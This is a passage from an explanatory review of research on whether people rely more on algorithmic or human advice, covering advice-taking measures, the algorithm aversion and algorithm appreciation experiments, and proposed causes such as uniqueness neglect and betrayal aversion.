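# Do people trust machines more or less than humans as advisers? Public distrust of new technology and the evidence on machine advice

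## What trust in advice means and how it is measured

People take advice from machines such as weather models, satellite navigation, the formulas that help banks decide on loans and, more recently, chatbots. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether people give such advice more or less weight than the same advice from another person. The answer matters because statistical formulas often forecast better than people do, and because even a good machine is sometimes wrong.

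The two best-known papers on whether people trust machine advice more than human advice seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts often chose a less accurate human over the model. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people follow the same advice more closely when they think an algorithm produced it. Both findings can be true, and much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as trust. The 2015 participants had seen the model err and chose whether its forecasts or a human's would determine their pay, while most of the 2019 participants had seen no track record and used the advice to revise their own estimates.

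### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is the belief that an adviser is competent and well-intentioned enough to rely on. Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the advice, whatever trust they report. Most later work takes this distinction from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See, which treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also have to depend on a system they do not much trust.

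Researchers have often treated trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour, as the same thing. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites two experiments on whether explaining a machine's reasoning makes people trust it more. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers defined trust as the share of cases in which participants went along with the machine. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions and then filled in a questionnaire. Explanations raised "trust" in the hotel experiment and left it unchanged in the admissions one. These results do not conflict, because only the questionnaire measured an attitude.

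Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on machines, not trust them. They say that trust leaves a person open to betrayal, and that a machine cannot betray anyone because it has no grasp of anyone's vulnerability. The objection has some force against the "well-intentioned" half of the definition, but a machine's makers and owners do have intentions. Trust in the company, agency or regulator that makes, runs or oversees a technology is called institutional trust, and people may well have it in mind when asked whether they trust a machine.

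Acceptance, by contrast, means approving of a technology's use in general. A patient may be glad that hospitals use diagnostic software and still ignore its diagnosis of a particular rash. People also commonly use a technology without accepting it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an international survey, found that half of Australians use AI regularly, although trust and acceptance are both low.

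### The standard advice experiment

Psychologists call the usual design the judge-advisor system, the "judge" being the person who has to decide. It has three steps.

1. The participant makes a first estimate, for instance of the weight of a man in a photograph.
2. The researcher shows a piece of advice under a source label, which is whatever people are told about who or what produced it.
3. The participant gives a revised estimate, often with a bonus for accuracy.

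Researchers randomly assign the label each participant sees and keep the advice the same. If people change their estimates more under one label, the label must be the cause. Researchers can do this without using false labels. Logg and colleagues, for example, averaged the estimates of earlier participants, so they could truthfully describe the result as either other people's view or an algorithm's output.

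The usual measure of reliance in this design is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first guesses 100, sees advice of 160 and revises to 130. The person has moved 30 of the 60 units towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Staying at 100 would give 0, and adopting 160 would give 1.

Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer should usually move halfway from their first guess to the advice. Suppose both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, with the same variance, s². If the person puts weight w on the advice and 1 − w on the first guess, the variance of the combined error is ((1 − w)² + w²)s². This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is half of s². But people tend to move only 30 to 35% of the way, according to the earlier studies that Logg and colleagues cite. A weight of 0.3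 on a machine's advice may therefore reflect only the ordinary habit of preferring one's own opinion, so studies of trust in machines also need to measure how much weight people put on human advice.

The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A person who starts at 158, sees advice of 160 and ends at 164 scores 3. Researchers commonly reduce values above 1 to 1 and set negative ones to 0, so a person who moves away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignores it.

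An average weight of advice can hide how individuals responded. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, point out that weights of advice tend to cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere between. An average of 0.3 could describe ten people who each moved a little, or three who adopted the advice fully and seven who ignored it. When they reanalysed the 2019 data, the extra weight for the algorithm came from the initial decision to decline, adopt or compromise, not from how far the compromisers moved. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the same kind of model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

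Advice can affect people even when its weight is 0. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports experiments in which advice close to a person's first opinion served as confirmation and made people more confident in their final answers, even when they kept their first answer.

When a question has only a right and a wrong answer, researchers can't measure how far people move towards the advice, so they count how often people switch answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-option questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot and then answered those five again. Asking for a decision both before and after the advice remains the norm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people's reliance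 fits the quality of a machine's advice, and 20 of them used this design. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or crowd workers, so the results may not apply to doctors or pilots.

### Choices, ratings, polls and conjoint experiments

A simpler approach is to have people bet. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants forecast how well ten business students had done and could earn a dollar for each forecast close enough to the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine the bonus for all ten. This choice has real stakes and is easy to interpret, but it is all or nothing, so people who would rather average the two forecasts can't show it. When the alternative to the machine is oneself, the choice also mixes distrust of machines with overconfidence. Logg and colleagues found that fewer people chose the algorithm when the alternative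 was their own estimate than when it was a stranger's.

Rating scales measure trust as an attitude more directly. Researchers may ask people to rate their confidence in a forecaster from 1 to 5, or average their answers to a longer questionnaire. However, these ratings predict behaviour poorly. Most participants in the 2015 research who said they were equally confident in the model and the human chose to have their bonus depend on the human's forecasts, especially if they had seen the model perform. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that a stated preference for one source did not predict whether or how people used its advice.

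People may also prefer one adviser without following its advice more closely. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which people making geopolitical forecasts first picked an adviser and then decided whether to revise. They tended to pick a human–algorithm hybrid when they could, but the source they picked made no difference to how they revised. The choice of measure can also reverse a finding. Studies that asked people to choose a forecaster had found that feedback on results turns them away from algorithms, while studies of advice-taking, in which people forecast from a series of past figures, had found the opposite. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) asked people forecasting from past figures to choose a forecaster, and the disagreement disappeared.

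Opinion polls reach far more people than laboratory experiments do. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and reports that over half are unwilling to trust AI. Polls are good for comparing countries and following opinion over time. But "AI" may mean a chatbot to one respondent and a driverless car to another, and a figure for distrust of AI cannot by itself show whether people trust machines less than humans. It also does not measure how many people use AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of people in the same survey use AI deliberately and regularly.

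A conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect on the choice. In an invented example, respondents see several pairs of medical advice services. The adviser may be a doctor or a program, the owner a hospital or a technology company, and the error rate 5% or 10%. If people choose hospital-owned services 56% of the time and company-owned ones 44%, hospital ownership raises the chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, averaged over the other features. The method can help show whether people object to the machine or to whoever runs it, which an ordinary poll does not separate. However, the choices are hypothetical, and the size of an effect depends on which other features the researchers include. An average can also hide a minority who care strongly about a feature.

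### Comparing results: effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a result into the effect size d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. In the 2019 experiment with the photograph, the average weight of advice was 0.45 for advice labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for advice labeled as a person's, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.35. The difference is 0.15 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.36, so d is 0.42.

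By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the weights followed a bell curve, a d of 0.42 would put the average person in the algorithm group above roughly 66% of the human-advice group. The weights actually cluster at 0 and 1, so the 66% is only a rough guide to how much the groups overlap. Using d removes the units but does not make the measures equivalent, so a d of 0.4 on a trust questionnaire is a different finding from a d of 0.4 in weight of advice.

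### Calibration, and why more trust is not always better

None of these measures alone shows whether people rely on a machine as much as they should. Calibration is the match between how much people rely on an adviser and how reliable the adviser is. Lee and See apply the term to trust and give examples of failure in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-relied on a faulty automated navigation system, leaving it alone for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, and the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. A campaign to raise trust in automation would have helped the mills but not the ship, whose crew already trusted it too much.

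In an experiment with right and wrong answers, over-reliance means following wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. A person who always follows a machine that is right 80% of the time will score 80% and never under-rely, but will over-rely whenever the machine is wrong. Agreement with correct advice does not show reliance either if the person already had the right answer. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer pair of measures that avoids this problem by counting only cases where exactly one of the person's first answer and the advice was right. One measures how often people abandon a wrong answer for right advice, and the other measures how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice.

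People often lack the information they need to calibrate their trust well. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants who got feedback after each conversation came to follow an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot still persuaded participants 48% of the time.

Whether people favour machines is a separate question from whether their trust is calibrated. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one random person and others that it came from an algorithm drawing on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24. By the reasoning behind the benchmark above, the average of n independent guesses should get a weight of n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one person and over 0.99 for 314. Participants therefore favoured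 the algorithm but under-relied on it by more than they under-relied on the person.

### The main views

Some researchers argue that people show algorithm aversion, meaning that they give a machine's advice less weight than equal or worse human advice, especially after seeing the machine make a mistake. Others argue for algorithm appreciation, meaning that people give advice more weight when they believe it comes from a machine. A third group expects people to prefer machines when accuracy, impartiality and a lack of personal motives seem to matter, because people apply a rule of thumb, called the machine heuristic, that machines have these qualities. Others think that experience with an adviser matters more than whether it is labelled human or machine, and that trust rises and falls with the machine's track record. Researchers in a separate tradition, which began with studies of nuclear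 power and genetically modified food, argue that the public judges a technology largely by the companies and governments behind it.

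## The view that people avoid machine advice

Researchers who hold this view think algorithm aversion leads people to make worse decisions. Evidence that people decide less well when they ignore formulas appeared about sixty years before the best-known evidence that they do ignore them.

### Statistical rules and expert judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules in predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. Such a rule multiplies each of a few facts about a case by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The rules did better than the experts. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gathered more evidence and argued in 1979 that crude weights are often good enough, and that even a rule that counts every fact equally can beat an expert. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions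 about health and behaviour. According to a summary by Dietvorst and colleagues, the rules outperformed people by 10% on average and beat them far more often than the reverse.

Consistency probably explains much of the advantage. An admissions officer may care most about essays in the morning and about grades in the afternoon, whereas a formula gives the same file the same score every time. But the officer may know something the formula doesn't, such as that an applicant was ill during an exam. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cites research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large changes to a formula's forecasts reduced the error, while their small changes did not help. So overruling a formula isn't always a mistake, but it usually is when the person has no information beyond what went into the formula, as in most of the experiments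 below.

Even so, many professionals make little use of formulas. The 2018 paper cites a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. In a separate survey of 240 firms, those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors, although they may also have been better run in other ways.

### The five experiments of 2015

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies to find out when people reject the better forecaster. In each one, participants forecast real outcomes and had to bet on either a human or a statistical model that used the same information.

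In Study 1, participants played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They saw eight facts about each of a number of past students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. They then predicted the student's percentile among classmates on a mix of grades, classmates' respect and career success. The researchers told them that analysts had built the model from the records of hundreds of past students. Before the bet, the researchers randomly put each participant in one of four conditions:

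- The control group had no practice and saw no forecasts.
- The human group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the right answer.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecast and the right answer for each.

Everyone then made their bet for ten more students, and each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result earned a dollar. The other studies changed the task, the payment or the human alternative, and the model was more accurate than the humans in all of them.

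| Study | Participants | What they forecast | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Business students' percentiles | Oneself | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 206 | Business students' percentiles | Oneself | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | US states' ranks by departing air passengers | Oneself | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036 | US states' ranks by departing air passengers | Oneself | 4.3 | 8.3 |
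| 4 | 354 | Business students' percentiles | An earlier participant | 22.0 | 26.6 |

Participants in Studies 3a and 3b bet on a single forecast, which earned them a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. The researchers ran Study 3b, a larger repeat of 3a, because some similar experiments before 3a had given weaker results.

People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often. *Algorithm Aversion* shows the shares only in a chart, but *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the Study 3b data, gives the counts. The model was chosen by 54% of the control group, 60% of those who had seen only their own results, 44% of those who had seen only the model's results, and 42% of those who had seen both. Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had.

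The size of the drop varied a good deal between studies. In Study 3b, people who had seen both forecasters chose the model 16 percentage points less often than people who had not seen the model. Dietvorst and colleagues' test statistics imply that the same gap was about 40 points in Study 1, a little over 20 in Study 4 and about 13 in Study 3a.

Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model make the smaller average error. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in Study 3a the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

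Overconfidence accounts for part of the result. In Study 2, everyone saw both the model's forecasts and their own, and the researchers varied how they paid for accuracy. People who only had to come within 20 percentiles to be paid were the least likely to choose the model. They were no less confident in the model than the others were, but they were more confident in themselves. In Study 4, people chose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's, instead of their own. More of them chose the model than in Study 1, but those who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it.

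### What it costs to leave the better forecaster

In Study 1, the average participant would have earned $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own, so participants who chose their own forecasts gave up about 22% of the expected bonus. In Study 3b, the loss was about 40%.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 shop managers each make 250 stock forecasts a year. A model's forecasts are off by 20 units on average, a manager's are off by 25, and each unit of error costs $10. A manager who ignores the model then loses 5 × $10 × 250 = $12,500 a year. If the managers behave like the participants in Study 3b, 43 of them will ignore the model before seeing it perform, at a total cost of $537,500 a year. After seeing it perform, 57 will ignore it, at a cost of $712,500. In this example, seeing the model make mistakes adds $175,000, about a quarter of the final loss.

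### Why a mistake might cost a machine more

Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after the same mistake. A driver who picks a slow route thinks little of it, but may stop using a navigation system that does the same. The confidence ratings in their studies, on a scale from 1 to 5, are consistent with this. In Study 1, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2, and those who had seen it perform rated theirs at 2.5 to 2.6. Seeing the human perform significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this, even though the human made larger mistakes than the model.

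Part of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15, and people who had seen their own results expected to get 8. Both estimates were about half the control group's. The asymmetry between the two appears in the confidence ratings and the bets.

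The human and the model in the 2015 studies also made different mistakes. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, compared reactions to the same mistake made by a human or an algorithm. In their study, 594 people read about a college that tested its method of screening applicants. The method, either an admissions officer or an algorithm, failed to spot 16 of 30 students who later dropped out. On a six-point scale of how serious and worrying the failure was, people rated the algorithm's failure 5.0 and the officer's 4.2. The algorithm was recommended for future use by 11% of people, and the officer by 55%.

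Those figures come from participants who read that human officers were the usual method. Other participants read that algorithms had done the job for ten years, that most of the field used them and that the system depended on them. They still judged the algorithm's failure more harshly, but the gap was 0.3 points instead of 0.8, and they recommended the officer and the algorithm about equally often, at 18% and 19%. In a second scenario, about testing loudspeakers for defects, making the algorithm the usual method reversed the preference, and participants recommended the failed algorithm 31% of the time and the failed human 7%. Some apparent dislike of machines may therefore be dislike of whatever is new, which should fade as machines become ordinary. The scenarios were hypothetical, though, and nobody lost money by choosing badly.

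The kind of mistake people see may also matter. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference paper by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, compares errors that a layperson can recognise with equally large errors that are harder to spot. Participants were more likely to avoid both a forecasting model and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, after seeing the obvious errors. But they avoided another person who made an obvious mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This counts against the 2015 explanation, which depends on people being more forgiving of humans. People may instead avoid machines because machines make more mistakes that no competent person would make.

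Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have since proposed another explanation, in research described by Chicago Booth, the business school. They suggest that people feel the difference between a perfect forecast and a near miss more strongly than the difference between a bad miss and a slightly worse one, which makes it attractive to gamble on a perfect forecast. Suppose a model always misses by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 the other half. The person's average error is 4.5, so the model is better. But if how bad an error feels is measured by its square root, the model scores 2 and the person averages 1.5, so the person seems better. In the experiments, people became more likely to prefer their own forecasts as outcomes became harder to predict, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. This explanation fits the 2015 data poorly in one respect,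 because participants in those studies thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

The 2018 follow-up tested whether people would use a model more if they could adjust its forecasts. In its first experiment, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and the researchers told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% did. In an online repeat with the airline task, the shares were 47%, 75% and 77%, in the same order.

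People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. In a third experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71% when they could change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Changing a forecast by 2 percentiles can do very little when it typically misses by 17.5, so people can't have wanted the adjustment mainly to fix the model's errors. They also didn't use the full amount, as those with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by 5.0 on average and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3.

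The effect also persisted after people received feedback on their errors. In the fourth experiment, everyone had to use the model for ten forecasts, which some people could adjust and others could not. After learning how large their errors had been, only the people who could not adjust the forecasts became less satisfied with the process and less confident in it. When everyone could then choose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust took the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. People whose options included adjusting by up to 10 percentiles made smaller errors than people whose options included unlimited adjustment, because the limit kept them closer to the model's forecasts.

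However, none of these experiments offered another person's forecasts. People may be just as unwilling to commit to a stranger's forecasts that they cannot adjust. If so, allowing adjustments helps because people want control, and the low uptake without them is weaker evidence of an aversion to machines than the paper's title suggests.

The main result also held for a different task. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals and offered them a model that missed by about 80 bicycles on average. Among those who could not adjust the model, 51% chose it, compared with 74% of those who could move its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles. Showing some participants graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day made little difference, with 64% choosing the model when they saw the graphs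 and 60% when they did not. The graphs may still have a small benefit, since the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

Most remedies are weaker than the right to adjust. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies and found an average effect of 0.23, which is small by the usual convention. It would put the average person who received the remedy above about 59% of those who did not. Changes to the setting in which people meet the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The researchers consider two remedies promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

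Percentages can be converted to the same scale for a rough comparison. The standard method is to divide the odds of choosing the model in one group by the odds in the other, take the natural logarithm and multiply by √3/π, or about 0.55. In the bicycle study, the odds were 65 to 23 with adjustment and 47 to 45 without, an effect size of 0.55. In Study 3b, seeing the model perform had an effect of 0.32 in the opposite direction. A typical remedy therefore has a somewhat weaker effect than watching a model make mistakes, and the right to adjust has a stronger one, although the studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

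*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies, with 1,167 participants and real payments, in which people used an algorithm more when its label described it as learning. This fits the ratings participants gave in 2015, when they considered the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

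### Other proposed causes

Participants in the 2015 studies also thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but they did not think this about US states. This suggests a worry specific to judgments about people. In medicine, researchers call it uniqueness neglect, the fear that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's own case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge studied it in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In one experiment, they offered students a free stress assessment, telling some that a doctor would make the diagnosis and others that a computer would. They told both groups that the diagnoses had been right in 82 to 85% of past cases. Of the students offered the doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered the computer. Further experiments linked this reluctance to uniqueness neglect. It was stronger among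 people who saw themselves as unusual, and it disappeared when the researchers described the computer's care as tailored to the individual. Participants had not seen the computer do anything, so their reluctance can't have come from seeing it make mistakes.

Some people object to machines on moral grounds, however accurate the machines are. Bigman and Gray reported nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), covering medicine, law, the military and driving. In one, participants objected more to a machine making a decision than to a human making it, even though they read that the decision had turned out well. The objection was associated with a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. It was weaker when the machine only advised a human who made the decision. Moral objections are therefore more relevant to handing decisions over to machines than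 to taking their advice.

Betrayal aversion, a strong dislike of being let down by someone who was supposed to be on one's side, seems to put people off human advisers more than machines. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) set up an experimental financial market in which a human adviser and an algorithmic one carried an identical risk of betraying the investor. Fear of betrayal made participants significantly less willing to hand decisions to the human, but not to the algorithm. As a result, those who faced the human adviser earned 20% less, a loss not seen with the algorithm. People may therefore be more willing to rely on a machine when they worry more about an adviser's motives than about its competence.

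### How far the finding holds

In Study 3b, 57% of the people who had not seen the model perform chose it over themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of machines. Dietvorst and colleagues accept this, and they expect people to use algorithms much more willingly when the errors are hidden. Their claim is about how people respond once they have seen the errors, and nearly every forecaster makes visible errors eventually. But people's willingness to use a model before seeing it perform also varies. In the 2018 experiments, only 32 to 47% chose a model they could not adjust, although they had seen none of its forecasts. They had read a figure for its average error, which may have put some of them off.

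Researchers also disagree about what counts as aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some scholars use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others use it for any disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a narrower measure, counting every rejection of correct machine advice as aversion, and finds almost the same rate among the American public (45.1%) and at the US military academy at West Point (44.4%). Without a matching figure for human advice, it is unclear whether people rejected the advice because it came from a machine.

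Replications have so far supported the central result more than the explanation for it. Besides the bicycle study, Müller-Trede and colleagues' four experiments included a direct replication of an influential earlier study, and their results suggest that obvious mistakes contributed to the aversion there as well. But averages hide large differences between people. In an investment experiment, *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* found that about as many people leaned towards funds managed by humans as towards funds managed by algorithms. People who expected more of the algorithms gave less weight to the algorithms' errors, so only some people seem to penalise a machine's mistakes heavily.

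## The view that people prefer machine advice

In the larger airline study of 2015, most people who had not seen the model perform chose it over their own judgment. Researchers who think people prefer machine advice treat this as the normal case, because people often have to decide whether to follow a machine without knowing its record. They expect people in that position to give a machine's advice more weight than another person's. The claim is narrower than the phrase "algorithm appreciation" may suggest, because the other person in the experiments was usually a stranger with no special skill.

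### Expert systems in the 1990s

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying rules taken from human specialists. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) studied how 84 people judged advice from such a program and from a human adviser when both gave the same arguments. People considered the program more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from the program and took the form of if–then rules. According to Logg and colleagues, participants agreed more with an argument if they believed the program had produced it.

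In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) tried to explain why people sometimes agree with an expert system that is wrong. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed with the incorrect advice every time. Compared with the other 35, they reported less mental effort, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the program and hardly studied its advice. This resembles automation bias, in which people follow an automated aid into errors they would have caught by checking for themselves.

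Logg and colleagues cite the 1999 study as evidence that people can still prefer machines after seeing one make mistakes. But people who hardly study the advice may never notice the mistakes. Comparing people who always agreed with the machine to those who sometimes disagreed also can't show whether either group would have checked a human adviser more carefully.

### The experiments of 2019

Logg and colleagues ran six experiments on how people respond to algorithms and asked other researchers to predict the result of one. In five of the experiments, Logg's team kept the advice the same, varied its stated source, and measured how much weight participants gave it. The table shows four of these five, and the other compared professional forecasters with the public.

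| Experiment | Participants | What they estimated | Human source named on the label | Weight of human advice | Weight of algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 202 | A person's weight from a photograph | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1B | 215 | Chart positions of ten songs | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 1C | 286 | How someone would rate a possible date | 48 other people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
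| 2 | 154 | The weight of the person in 1A | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In Experiment 1A, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so people who moved further towards the advice became more accurate. The algorithm label also increased people's confidence more than the human label did. On average, their estimate of the chance that they were within 10 pounds of the truth rose from 71% to 80% under the algorithm label and from 71% to 75% under the human label. People who were more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm more weight, but older people gave it as much weight as younger people did.

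The next two experiments dealt more with matters of taste. In 1B, participants saw a graph of each song's past positions on the Billboard Hot 100 and forecast its position that week. In 1C, participants read about a man, Mike, or a woman, Julia, and saw a photograph of a possible date. They predicted how attractive and funny Mike or Julia would find this person, and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. Logg and colleagues chose this as the most subjective task they could think of, and the gap between the labels was still 0.12.

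The two labels in Experiment 1A described almost the same thing: the average of earlier participants' estimates, or the output of an algorithm that had run calculations on such estimates. People gave the advice one and a half times as much weight when it was attributed to the algorithm. They also gave the average of many people's estimates no more weight than people in Experiment 2 gave to one stranger's estimate. This comparison is rough because the samples differed, but the average deserved far more weight than the stranger's estimate. Part of algorithm appreciation may therefore come from people underestimating how good an average of many ordinary guesses is. Giving the algorithm some extra weight is easier to justify in Experiment 2, where the human adviser was a single participant.

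Experiment 2 also tested whether the preference depends on seeing only one adviser at a time. A third group read about both advisers and chose which one to hear from. Of these 52 people, 39 (75%) picked the algorithm.

These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues recruited 119 researchers, mostly through the mailing list of a scholarly society for the study of judgment, and offered them a chance at $100 for accurately predicting the results of experiment 1C. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's advice, but people had given human advice about 0.12 less. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

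### Choosing between an algorithm and oneself

Experiment 3 used the airline task from the 2015 research, with 403 people and a bonus of up to a dollar. Before making any forecast, participants chose whose estimate would determine their pay. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger, which seems to explain the drop from 88% to 66%.

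The gap between 88% and 66% is an effect size of about 0.73, using the conversion applied earlier to the bicycle study. Seeing the model perform had an effect of 0.32 in Study 3b of 2015. So on this task, it mattered more whether the human alternative was oneself or a stranger than whether people had seen the model's mistakes.

### Professional forecasters

Experiment 4 compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Most of the professionals were US government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated weight from the photograph and gave probabilities for three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European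 Union before July 2017. They then saw advice, attributed either to people or to an algorithm, and could revise their answers.

The public again gave the algorithm more weight. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the 30% typical in advice experiments. This general resistance to advice removed the algorithm's advantage without producing a clear preference for humans.

It also seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, a measure of error that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score is twice the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0). Tesla fell short of 80,000 cars, and the advice had put the chance of reaching that number at 20%. Suppose someone started at 60%,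 which scores 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. Moving halfway to the advice gives 40% and a score of 0.32. Moving only a tenth of the way gives 56% and a score of 0.63, which leaves most of the original error.

Forecasters can benefit from advice that is no better than their own estimates, because averaging two equally good estimates with different mistakes usually reduces the error. The professionals and the public were about equally accurate with human advice, but the public was more accurate than the professionals with the algorithm's advice, which it followed more closely.

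The accuracy result is less secure than the reliance result because it depends on only three events. The advice gave the cyber sanctions a 12% chance, but they happened two days before the deadline. Someone who fully adopted the advice would have averaged 0.68 over the three events, which is worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. The professionals also differed from the public in other ways, such as being nearly all men, so their experience may not explain why they resisted advice.

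### Decisions made about a person

People who take advice still make the final decision themselves, but a loan applicant has to accept someone else's decision. The applicant may want a human to make it, even if they would happily use a machine's estimate of next month's sales. Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?* (2022), asked over 4,000 people in the United States to imagine one of four decisions about themselves: whether a coffee shop would give them a gift card, a bank would lend them money, researchers would admit them to a trial of a promising treatment, or a traffic court would fine them. The survey randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, described how the two compared, and then offered the chance to switch.

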